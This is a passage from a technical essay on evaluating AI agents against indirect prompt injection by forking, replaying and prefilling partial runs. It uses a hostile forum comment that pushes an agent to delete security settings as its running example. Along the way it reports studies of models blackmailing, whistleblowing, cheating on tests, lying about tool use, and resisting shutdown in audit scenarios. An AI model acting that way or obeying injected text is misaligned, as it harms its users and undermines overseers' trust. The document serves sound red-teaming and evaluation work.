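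The researchers took reasoning that had ended in blackmail and found the five most influential positions by regenerating the text from each sentence 100 times. At these positions they inserted a sentence that might discourage the blackmail, such as one expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. They obtained a fourth kind by having the model continue from the same position many times and keeping continuations that happened to express the intended meaning.

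The effects of the first three kinds on the final decision clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The table shows the model's immediate reaction, including in a repeat of the experiment on mathematics problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
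|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but the models often returned to their earlier course soon afterwards, which helps explain the small effect on the outcome. In mathematics, by contrast, the models ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The resampled sentences in the blackmail scenario tended to be more specific, so part of their advantage may come from fitting the situation better. A careful writer could imitate that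 specificity.

The same approach works for actions. To make turn 31 a listing of the security directory, the tester can sample that turn repeatedly until the agent chooses the command. If the agent does so 2% of the time, this takes about 50 samples of a single turn, and the tester also learns how rare the situation is. If the command never appears in several hundred samples, the agent would hardly ever reach the state being tested. A sampled action also comes with the model's own reasoning, which the tester usually can't write for a commercial model. The evidence from *Thought Branches* only partly applies to actions, because a model can disregard a sentence in its reasoning, but a forced command changes the machine whether or not it suits the agent's plan.

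Removing a step raises a different problem, because the model may bring it back. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated a deleted idea a few sentences later. When they ignored this, all types of sentence seemed about equally influential. When they counted only continuations in which the idea stayed away, sentences that formed a plan had more influence than others, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect. Similarly, if the tester removes a safety check at turn 31 and the agent performs it at turn 32 instead, the check will look unimportant. Counting such cases separately helps, but the continuations without the check are no longer a random sample, since something else in them may have led the agent to skip it.

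### Where later tool results come from

After the change, the recording is no longer a reliable source of tool results. The agent may issue a command at turn 32 that the recording does not contain. A familiar command can be a problem too. If the agent removed a package at turn 31 and checks its version at turn 34, the recorded output still shows it as installed. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, therefore treats each step as dependent on all earlier ones and re-executes everything after a change. The tester has three possible sources for the new results:

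| Source | Command already in the recording | New command | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored environment | Executed again | Executed | Missing state, or real harm to outside services |
| Recorded results | Old output, even if the state has changed | No output available | Contradictions and lost runs |
| A second model | Old output, copied or adapted | Invented output | Plausible but false results |

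A restored environment is the best choice for local commands, within what the snapshot covers. Recorded results are most useful for outside services that the tester can't restore. Li, Wang and colleagues recorded web requests and replies while a known correct solution ran. During training, their software returned a recorded reply when a request's method, address and content matched those of a recorded request, and they excluded tasks with mismatches. Excluding such tasks makes sense in training but would distort an attack test. An agent that obeys an attacker and sends a password to an unfamiliar address makes a request that has no recorded reply. If the tester discards that run, the attack success rate comes out too low.

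Recorded user messages can go stale in the same way. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's original messages and let the model rewrite its later replies. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final answer. They note that these effects hold only for the recorded messages. A real user who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would probably have written something else next. The 63.7% may also overstate the effect, because they measured improvement against the original outcome, and conversations chosen for a bad outcome can improve by chance on a second attempt.

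A second language model can instead write the result a tool would have returned. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 120,000 recorded runs in which employees had used the company's software agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the recorded runs, GPT-5.5 replaced it in the replays, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The researchers used simulated tools because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage they were trying to predict.

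The simulator had four aids. It could read the original run, so that an identical command received an identical result. It had the code repository as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands that needed no network. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to network services. In a test, a GPT-5.4 judge had to tell which of two continuations of the same conversation was real and which was simulated. The judge mistook the simulation for the real run in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, about what guessing would produce.

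The judge may have missed errors in the simulated outputs, because it was the same model as the simulator and could share its blind spots. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as happens when an attack succeeds. A simulator that is given the recording also receives the hostile comment, which could influence its outputs. A tester can reduce these risks by running every local command in a restored environment and simulating only the outside services.

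### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues developed the tool simulator for a wider study of how a new model will behave in ordinary use rather than under attack. They sampled user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to that message and had the new model write the next response. In the terms of *Causal Agent Replay*, this changed the policy. A grading model checked the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about tool use. After release, the same grader measured how often these occurred in real conversations. The researchers could therefore compare their results with the model's actual behaviour, which is rarely possible in attack testing.

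The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. On the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and its advantage appeared mainly where rates did change. The researchers updated their software after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the real rates.

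When prompted to judge whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 also classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). For conventional tests, the rate was at least 98.9% in each group.

The most useful part of the study for the question of partial runs is its analysis of error. The forecast for GPT-5.4 came from GPT-5.4 continuing conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2. After release, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. This allowed them to separate two sources of error:

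real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes ÷ rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes)

The first factor measures environment fidelity. The model and the prefixes are the same on both sides, so apart from chance, any difference comes from how the researchers ran the model and its tools. The second factor measures prefix fidelity, because only the source of the conversations differs. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

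The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, a much smaller error. With perfect environment fidelity, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Since the error from the environment multiplies the remaining error, the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the models through different software from that used in production, a mismatch they have since corrected.

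This gives testers a reason to check the environment before worrying about who wrote the prefix. It is weaker evidence that off-policy prefixes are harmless, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related. The second factor also combines the effects of another model writing the earlier replies and of the conversations taking place some weeks earlier, which could have offset each other. A 2.5-fold error would also matter in an attack test, where it could turn a true success rate of 20% into an estimate of 8% or 50%.

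Random sampling of ordinary conversations also misses rare events. OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and describes the method as a complement to red teaming. A targeted injection may never occur in such a sample, so the tester has to insert one.

Regenerating one response also leaves out how the user would have reacted and how the model would have behaved over several exchanges, although preliminary trials with more exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It would miss an attack that gains the agent's trust in one response and exploits it in the next. The method always starts at a user message. In the installation task the user writes only once, at the beginning, so regenerating the response would mean repeating all 40 turns. To start at turn 31, the tester has to cut into the middle of a response, with programs half installed and the agent's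 plan half complete. The deployment study did not measure how accurate forecasts from such a point are.

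## Starting from a history the agent did not write

Forks and replays need a recorded run that reached the point of interest, and the tester may not have one. The agent may never have opened the forum thread, or the tester may want five companies' agents to read the comment after the same 30 turns. In either case, the tester can supply the first 30 turns as a prefilled history and let the agent begin at turn 31.

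### Building the history for the installation task

The tester has to make the messages, the tools and the machine agree with each other. One way to do this is as follows:

1. **Fix the facts.** List the operating system, package versions, file locations, dates and cause of the library error before writing any turns. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* applies the same idea to automated tests, taking the system prompt and tools from a document written in advance.
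2. **Write or borrow the turns, then execute them.** Run each command on a clean machine and copy the real output into the history. The disk then matches what the history describes. If a command fails, rewrite the turn and leave the output as it is. Save a checkpoint at the end.
3. **Match the tool format.** Earlier calls need the same tool names, arguments and output format as the calls the agent will make from turn 31 on. The agent's software may also add notes of its own. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* gives the example of a note that names the real working directory and so contradicts the invented scenario.
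4. **Insert the attack.** Put the hostile comment in the tool result at turn 30 and on the forum page itself. Anthropic advises developers to send untrusted files only inside tool results. If the tester pastes the comment into a user message instead, the test measures whether the agent obeys its user.
5. **Try a harmless version.** Replace the comment with one that contains only correct installation steps, and run at least 20 continuations.

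In the harmless version, the agent should carry on with the installation. If it instead reinstalls a library it supposedly has, rereads a file it has just read or asks what it is meant to be doing, the history or the machine is probably faulty. If none of 20 continuations shows any of these signs, their true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 continuations, the limit falls to about 5%. The harmless version also shows how often the agent deletes the security directory when no attacker prompts it to.

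Even if the agent continues normally from a history it did not write, it might never have produced that history itself. Someone who writes 30 turns by hand will probably leave out most of the wrong guesses and repeated commands found in real runs. An agent may be more willing to try a stranger's fix when its history shows a string of failures than when it shows steady progress.

### Sources for the earlier turns

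The tester can write the turns or take them from another model's run, an earlier run of the tested model, or production logs, which are records of real use.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Hours of writing, few or no model calls | Depends on the writer; often too tidy | Almost complete |
| Another model | At least one run of that model | Real commands and errors, but another model's habits | Moderate: the tester can choose among runs |
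| Tested model's earlier run | One or more whole runs | Highest, if the instructions and tools are unchanged | Low: the agent may never reach the desired state |
| Production logs | Few model calls, but much work on privacy and on rebuilding the environment | Real users and tasks, often with an older model | Lowest: the tester can only select |

Starting from another model's run is a reasonable compromise when comparing several companies' agents. A developer that wants to predict ordinary behaviour has more reason to use production logs, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. However, logs rarely include the machine's state at the time.

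The tester can also combine sources by starting from the tested model's own run and changing as little as possible. If the test requires administrator rights at turn 12, the tester can edit that turn, rerun the later commands and correct any outputs that change. Most of the history is still the agent's own decisions, but the run is no longer fully on-policy.

### From InjecAgent to AURA-Eval

InjecAgent, a benchmark that Zhan, Liang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early test of indirect prompt injection from a supplied state. The agent starts just after one tool call, whose result contains the hostile instruction. Every model therefore reads the attack without a long run beforehand. The history is too short to include evidence from earlier turns.

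Some later benchmarks had the agent do more of the task itself. AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests attacks and defences in a dynamic environment, and RedTeamCUA lets testers run the whole task or start the agent at the hostile page. Other researchers still supplied the starting point but varied its contents. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) does this for accidents in ordinary tool use, such as an agent shutting down a computer that someone depends on.

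The test cases start every model at the same decision point so that differences in the results come from the next decision and not from the path that led to it. They come from 157 recorded interactions in R-Judge, an earlier collection for testing whether models recognize risks. Each record contains a user's instruction and a trajectory that includes the agent's thoughts.

To test step i, the researchers cut the record just before it. The model reads the instruction and the first i − 1 steps, then writes the next thought and action. They cut each record where the risk first appears and, where suitable, again just before the risky action. This gave 211 starting points. In a smart-home task, the earlier cut tests whether the model recognizes that some devices are unsafe to switch off. The later cut tests whether it uses the list of devices it has retrieved to leave the refrigerator and security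 camera on.

A language model then edits the user's message or the tool results to change one property of the situation. Six of the properties affect how serious the risk is:

- how harmful the action's direct output is;
- how many people or things it touches;
- how vulnerable they are;
- how much else depends on the affected component;
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect;
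- whether anyone can undo it.

For example, a computer due to shut down at midnight might be running video-editing software in one version and an intensive-care monitor in another. Five other properties affect how hard the risk is to notice. A panel of models rejects any edit that changes more than the intended property. The recorded agent's intermediate steps stay the same, which keeps the versions comparable. But that agent never saw the edited text, so some of its steps may be odd responses to it.

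Shang and colleagues also wrote pairs of cases that differ in whether the agent can do what the user asked without causing harm. A case has a safe path if some action both carries out the request and avoids the risk. If no action does both, the agent should ask, refuse or suggest something else. Without such pairs, a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

They tested 20 models on 1,249 cases, and a panel of three models judged the answers. The most capable general-purpose models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases with a safe path and 27–40% of cases without one. For the other general-purpose models with public weights, the ranges were 12–22% and 58–83%. All 20 models did worse without a safe path, and this also held in the 408 matched pairs. Without a safe path, the most capable models most often proposed an alternative,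 while the open-weight models more often did what the user had asked.

Removing oversight had the largest effect on cases that had been safe. Of 86 answers that were safe in the original version, 45 became unsafe once nobody could review the action beforehand. Increasing the number of people or things affected made 14 of 78 safe answers unsafe. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the cases were selected for having been safe the first time. The count also depends on the definition of unsafe. In one case, models that had first held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company shared it when the user had approved this in advance and then become unavailable. Some people would regard that as following instructions.

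The judges are another source of error. On 84 samples, a five-model version of the panel agreed with human safe/unsafe labels 78.6% of the time. That agreement is high enough to support the large gap between cases with and without a safe path, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

AURA-Eval measures a single decision. Many of the capable models' unsafe answers were steps to gather information, after which a real agent might have stopped or gone ahead. In the installation task, an agent might list the security directory at turn 31 and delete it at turn 33, so the tester needs a working machine and several more turns to see whether it does.

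Editing the history is also useful for testing attacks. A tester could prepare two histories that end with the same hostile comment, one in which the user approves each command before it runs and one in which commands run without review. The difference in attack success would show how much the agent relies on someone else to catch its mistakes, at least after that history.

### Rollback and prefill in Petri

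Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, generates much of the scenario during the test. One model, the auditor, receives a short description of a behaviour to look for and invents a user, instructions, tools and tool results for the model under test, called the target. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

The target normally writes its own turns, so they are on-policy within the invented setting. The auditor can intervene in this history through prefill, where it writes part of the target's side of the conversation, or rollback, where it returns the target to an earlier point and tries something else. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that after a rollback the target has no record of the abandoned branch, while the auditor remembers all of it. In the standard version no real code runs, so there is no machine to restore.

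In the documentation's example, a user who is becoming manic wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll back the conversation and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. In the installation task, the auditor could return to turn 30 after each refusal and reword the comment. Retrying this way is useful for finding attacks but not for estimating how often they succeed.

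Caching matters if the tester counts successes across branches. Meridian Labs' release notes describe a cache that stores the target's replies separately for each branch, even when two branches have identical inputs. With a shared cache, the second branch could receive the first one's reply, and the tester would count one random draw twice.

Anthropic designed *Petri 2.0* (2026) to make the tests harder to recognize. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The developers also revised the existing scenarios and added 70 new ones. On Claude models, the classifier and the revisions together reduced signs that the target suspected a test by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the revisions alone.

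As a side effect, the revisions often moved the opportunity for misbehaviour to a later point and surrounded it with routine material. Some targets then missed it, which partly explains why several models scored lower for taking drastic action unprompted. In a long task, a prefilled history can put the agent directly in front of the opportunity, but it can't show how often the agent would notice it unaided.

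In version 3, Anthropic split the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently, and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it would use in deployment. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target gets its real system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor intercepts most tool calls and invents the results. Dish therefore handles the tool format in step 3 above, but the auditor still has to keep its invented files and outputs consistent.

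The current version turns rollback on and prefill off by default. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that prefill is off because many frontier models no longer allow it.

### Measuring how real a test looks

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether Petri's auditor produces more convincing coding tasks when it has real material to work from. They gave it system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual use, and measured the realism win rate. A judge model reads one test transcript and one transcript of real use, and has to pick out the test. The researchers repeat this with each real transcript in a set:

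realism win rate = pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for real use ÷ all pairs

A judge that could only guess would give a rate of about 50%.

The main experiment ran ten audits of each of five scenarios. To see whether the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would cheat, the researchers asked it to fix a program that could not pass one of its tests and explicitly told it not to change the tests. They compared each transcript with real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The average realism win rate was 4.6% with the standard auditor and 32.8% with the real material. The judge made far more mistakes with the real material, though it could still usually identify the test.

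Real material helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In another test, the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. The win rate stayed near zero with the real material alone. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with the real material raised it to 19.3%. These comparisons used a mixed set of real conversations, some harmful or unusual. When the judge compared real conversations with one another, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. A low win rate can therefore mean that the judge associates harm with testing. A comment that tells the agent to delete security settings might look like a test even on an accurately prepared machine.

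A judge's suspicion also doesn't show that the target behaved differently. Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often as the transcripts became more realistic. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often, but the estimates were very uncertain.

Kissane and colleagues also tested whether the judge found another model's turns less convincing than its own. For one scenario, they ran ten audits with Sonnet 4.5 as the target and ten with DeepSeek v3.2, then had both models judge the transcripts. Neither judge's scores differed notably depending on which model had written the turns. This is mildly encouraging for borrowed histories, but the judges were reading finished transcripts. A model that has to continue from turns presented as its own may respond differently.

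### What developers still allow

A request to Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 can contain earlier user and assistant messages, so a tester can supply 30 complete turns. Both models reject requests that end with an unfinished assistant turn or force a particular tool call. In place of the unfinished turn, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends instructions in the system prompt. The tester therefore can't write the first half of turn 31 or force the agent to use the shell there, but can write all of turn 31, execute its command and let the agent begin at turn 32.

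Supplied turns usually have no valid reasoning attached. On Claude models that adjust how much they reason, Anthropic does not require earlier assistant turns to begin with a reasoning block. The tester can't add invented reasoning, because the service uses the encrypted copy of the reasoning and ignores any text added to an empty block. On some models, an incompatible history can make the service turn off reasoning for a request without reporting an error. Unless the tester checks that the response contains a reasoning block, the test may apply to a weaker agent than intended.

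Even a recording of the same model can lose its reasoning. Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If an outside tester continues a customer's recording, the service removes the blocks and the request still succeeds. An optional setting makes the response list what the service removed, and testers should keep that list with their results. Reasoning can also be lost when switching models. On Anthropic's own service, Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.2. A comparison that gives both models the same recording may therefore give one more information than the other.

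OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a similar limit. Models can reuse encrypted reasoning only from their own family, so the GPT-5.6 models can read one another's reasoning but not GPT-5.5's. When a conversation switches to a model from another family, the service leaves out the old reasoning.

For Gemini 3, Google checks signatures only on tool calls made after the latest user message. A tester can therefore supply older calls without signatures if a user message follows them. In the installation task, this would mean adding a message such as "please continue" after turn 30. The agent would then see a new user instruction directly after the hostile comment, which could change how it responds. Using Google Cloud's placeholder signature avoids the extra message but reduces performance.

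The table compares Fable 5.2 with a model whose weights the tester holds.

| Supplied history | Claude Fable 5.2 | Model the tester runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete turns from a person or another model, without reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| The model's own unchanged recording, with reasoning | Yes, from the same or a linked account | Yes |
| The model's own recording with an early turn changed | Yes, but without the reasoning after the change | Yes |
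| Reasoning written by the tester | No | Yes |
| A half-written final turn | No | Yes |

Most tests of long tasks only need to supply whole past turns, so testers can still run them on current commercial models. Experiments that insert sentences into a model's reasoning, as Macar and colleagues did, require either a model that testers run themselves or the access that a model's developer has.

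## How much partial runs save

If a tester tries 100 wordings of the hostile comment once each, whole runs take 4,000 turns, 3.9 times as many as the 1,030 needed with forks of one shared prefix. Cost usually falls by less, because the turns after the fork come late in the task, when the agent has the most history to read.

### The cost of rereading the history

Let each turn add one unit of text to the history, and leave out the cost of the text the model writes. The software sends the whole history with every call, so turn 1 reads one unit and turn 40 reads 40. A whole run reads

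1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 units,

while turns 31 to 40 read 31 + 32 + … + 40 = 355 units. Skipping the first 30 turns removes 75% of the turns but only 57% of the input. In general, skipping a fraction f of a long run removes about f² of the input.

For all 100 wordings, whole runs read 82,000 units, about 2.3 times as many as the forked version. The forked version reads 35,965 units, with 465 for the prefix and 35,500 for the forks.

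### Prompt caching

Few testers pay full price for every unit, because providers offer prompt caching. A model computes intermediate results for each piece of text in a prompt, and it can reuse them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Providers store these results for a limited time and charge less for the repeated part.

If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, a whole run with 40 new units and 780 repeated ones costs as much as 118 units at full price. A fork with 10 new units and 345 repeated ones costs as much as 44.5. Over 100 wordings, whole runs cost 2.6 times as much as forking.

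Some current discounts are much larger. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, repeated text costs 0.025 times the normal input price on Claude Fable 5.2, 0.05 times on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.1 times on most older models. OpenAI charges 0.05 times the normal price on GPT-6.2 Astra and three other models, and 0.1 times on most others since GPT-5.6. Both companies charge 1.25 times the normal price to store new text for the shortest period. The table includes this storage charge and gives costs in units of normal-price input.

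| Price of repeated text | 100 whole runs | One prefix and 100 forks | Saving | Saving if every fork misses the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 82,000 | 35,965 | 2.3 times | – |
| 0.1 | 12,800 | 4,781 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.05 | 8,900 | 3,034 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.025 | 6,950 | 2,161 | 3.2 times | 1.2 times |

As repeated text gets cheaper, the cost depends more on the number of new turns, and the saving from forking approaches 3.9 times. Counting the model's own output also raises the saving. If the model writes a fifth of each unit and output is priced at five times the input rate, the saving on Fable 5.2 rises from 3.2 to 3.4 times.

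Caching also saves more than forking does. At Fable 5.2's prices, caching cuts the cost of a whole run by a factor of almost 12, and forking then cuts it by a further factor of about three. Caching is the better one to set up first, since it doesn't change what the agent sees.

The last column of the table covers the case where the provider no longer holds the prefix when a fork starts. The provider then charges for all 30 earlier turns again at the storage rate. On Fable 5.2, this raises the fork's price from 21 units to 58 and removes most of the benefit of forking.

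Cache misses are easy to cause by accident. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used the stored text. If forks run one after another and each takes six minutes, the shared prefix may be gone before the next one starts. A one-hour lifetime costs twice the normal input price. For the 30 shared turns, this adds 22.5 units, while a single miss adds about 37, so the longer lifetime saves money if it prevents one miss. OpenAI offers a lifetime of 30 minutes, or 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price.

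Starting all the forks at once can also cause cache misses. On Anthropic's service, stored text becomes available only when the first response begins, so 100 simultaneous forks of an expired prefix would all miss the cache. If the tester starts one fork and waits for its response to begin, the other 99 can use the stored text. OpenAI lets customers load a prefix in advance without generating a response. It also warns that traffic above 15 requests a minute can spill over to other machines, so a burst of forks may run more slowly.

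The tester should also mark the end of the shared prefix just before the comment, which differs in each fork. Anthropic's automatic setting puts the mark at the end of the latest message, which includes the comment. If the entries from the original run have expired, each fork then stores a prefix that no other fork can use. Changing the tool definitions invalidates the whole stored prefix, and editing turn 12 invalidates everything from that turn on.

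### Machines, storage and labour

At 1,000 tokens per unit and Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the 100 whole runs cost about $56 and the forked version about $17. Anthropic also charges $0.08 per hour to run an agent session on its machines. If a turn takes a minute, machine time adds $5.30 to the cost of the whole runs and $1.40 to the cost of the forked version.

Storage is also cheap at this scale. Forty full checkpoints of 8 GB each take up 320 GB, which would cost about $16 a month at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte.

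Labour can easily cost more than forking saves. In this example the tester saves less than $40, perhaps the price of an hour of an engineer's time, and building a restorable environment or writing a consistent 30-turn history takes longer than that. The unchanged-restore test with 40 checkpoints needs 80 whole runs and 200 continuations, which use about 9,800 units. Each later fork saves 48 units over a whole run, so it takes about 200 forks to save as much as the test used. A tester with 100 wordings and one task may do better with whole runs, but a company that attacks every new model on hundreds of tasks can reuse the same environments many times.

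Starting the agent at turn 31 instead of turn 1 also doesn't reduce the cost of inventing the attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) compares two automatic attackers that require the same work from the agent under attack. AutoPI, which adds one short model call per attempt, made about 100 attempts a minute on two graphics processors. PIMiner, which processes a long library of strategies and the previous run for each attempt, made about two a minute on the same hardware. If writing each wording of an attack costs as much as a fork, the saving on Fable 5.2 falls from 3.2 times to 2.1 times.

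Forking can save time even where it saves little money. When each new wording depends on how the last one failed, the attempts have to run one after another, and an attempt of ten turns takes roughly a quarter as long as one of 40. In Wu and colleagues' interruption experiment on 50 command-line tasks, restarting from the first step raised the median completion time by 55% with a live model and by 81% with recorded actions.

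### Savings in published studies

Forking suits the installation task because the comment appears three-quarters of the way through. In many tests the agent reads the hostile text much earlier. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned three benchmarks of ordinary agent tasks into injection tests. Its software searches for a working attack by replaying the recorded actions up to the injection, inserting a candidate text and letting the agent continue. It revises the text after each failure, for up to 12 rounds.

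The table shows the median position of the injection in each benchmark and how much skipping the turns before it would save, according to the f² rule.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Position of the injection | Turns saved | Uncached input saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Personal assistant | 40% of the way through | 40% | 16% |
| VitaBench | Customer service | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 8% | 8% | Under 1% |

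On Terminal-Bench, agents typically read the file containing the hostile text in their first command, so there is almost no prefix to skip. Creating an attack, including the search, cost only $0.32 to $0.39. Evaluating the defences cost more than creating the attacks.

Wang and colleagues also save turns by stopping some runs early. If the attack is meant to alter an action that the task already includes, such as by changing the amount of a payment, they stop at most ten steps after the injection. They let the run continue if the attack adds a new action, as the one in the installation task does. Stopping both whole runs and forks of that task at turn 33 would raise the saving on Fable 5.2 from 3.2 to 8.3 times, but the tester would miss an agent that deletes the directory at turn 36.

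Researchers who train agents also fork runs, but to learn which decisions led to success. Their forks take the same resources, and they usually fork at random points. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that such a fork takes half the resources of a full run on average. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore equates M full runs with N forks each to M(1 + N/2) full runs. With two forks per run, the same resources produce 1.5 times as many endings as full runs alone, which matches the figure that *R²-Searcher* (2026) derives for its own training. Adding more forks per run raises this ratio, but never above two.

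These formulas assume that every turn takes the same amount of compute. Without caching, a fork from a random point reads about two-thirds as many tokens as a full run, so the saving is even smaller. In the training runs of *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), forked versions used 0.25 to 0.34 billion tokens, 16–38% fewer than the 0.40 billion used by the main unforked version.

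Li and colleagues forked each training run up to four times, spending 164 GPU-hours on the full runs and 133 on the forks. Up to four extra endings therefore took less compute than one more full run. The benefit depended on low overhead for saving, restoring and replaying. In a smaller experiment with a fixed budget, forking raised the share of solved tasks from 33.4% to 36.2%. The share fell to 34.8% when the researchers doubled that overhead, and to 33.2%, slightly below training without forks, when they quadrupled it.

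### Why forks of one prefix are not independent

These comparisons all count endings, but a tester estimating how often an attack works also has to consider how much evidence each ending adds. Forks of one prefix share everything that happened in the first 30 turns, including any failures that make the agent more willing to try a stranger's advice.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the variance of an agent's average score into differences between tasks and chance differences between attempts at the same task. The same calculation works for prefixes and forks. Let B be the variance of the attack's success rate between prefixes, and W the average variance between forks of the same prefix. With m prefixes and n forks of each, the estimated success rate has variance

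B/m + W/(mn).

The correlation between two forks of the same prefix is r = B/(B + W). Substituting it gives

variance = (B + W) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / (mn).

The same number of independent whole runs would give a variance of (B + W)/(mn). The forks are therefore worth only

mn / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent runs, a number known as the effective sample size.

Suppose an attack succeeds 36% of the time after five-ninths of the prefixes and never after the others. Its overall success rate is 20%, and r is 0.2. One hundred forks of one prefix give as much information about the overall rate as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent runs. More forks can never raise this above five. The standard error of the estimated overall rate is 18 percentage points, compared with 4 for 100 whole runs. The tester would probably report a rate near 36% or near zero, depending on the prefix.

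There is little direct evidence on r in attack tests. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, but these reflect differences between tasks. Prefixes of a single task probably differ less from one another than separate tasks do.

Li and colleagues measured how the outcomes of a run and its fork varied together within groups of runs with the same task and similar opening steps. The covariance rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end. Because a success-or-failure outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, the correlation was at least about 0.18 early in training and 0.51 at the end. The runs were bug repairs by a small model, and each fork had to take a different action at the point where it split off, so the values in attack tests could be quite different.

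A tester can estimate r from a pilot with two forks from each of many prefixes:

r = (share of pairs in which both forks succeed − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the overall success rate. At a rate of 20%, both forks would succeed in 4% of pairs if they were independent. If both succeed in 7.2%, r is 0.2. Because such pairs are rare, the pilot needs a few hundred prefixes to give more than a rough value.

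### The best number of forks per prefix

When the number of attempts is fixed, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding tasks before repeating them. They assume a repeat uses as many resources as a first attempt on a new task. But another fork from an existing prefix uses fewer resources than running a new prefix and forking from it, so taking several forks from each prefix can be worthwhile.

Let P be the cost of a prefix and F the cost of a fork. A budget of C pays for m = C/(P + nF) prefixes with n forks each. Putting this into the formula for the variance gives a quantity proportional to

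(P + nF) × (r + (1 − r)/n) = Pr + F(1 − r) + nFr + P(1 − r)/n.

Only the last two terms depend on n. More forks per prefix raise the first of them and lower the second, and their sum is smallest when

n = √( (P/F) × (1 − r)/r ).

At Fable 5.2's prices, P is 48.4 units and F is 21.1, so a whole run costs 69.5 units. When r is 0.2, the best n is 3.0. The table compares this result with those for other values of r, with n rounded to a whole number.

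| r | Best forks per prefix | Cost per effective run | Saving against whole runs | Cost per effective run with 100 forks of one prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
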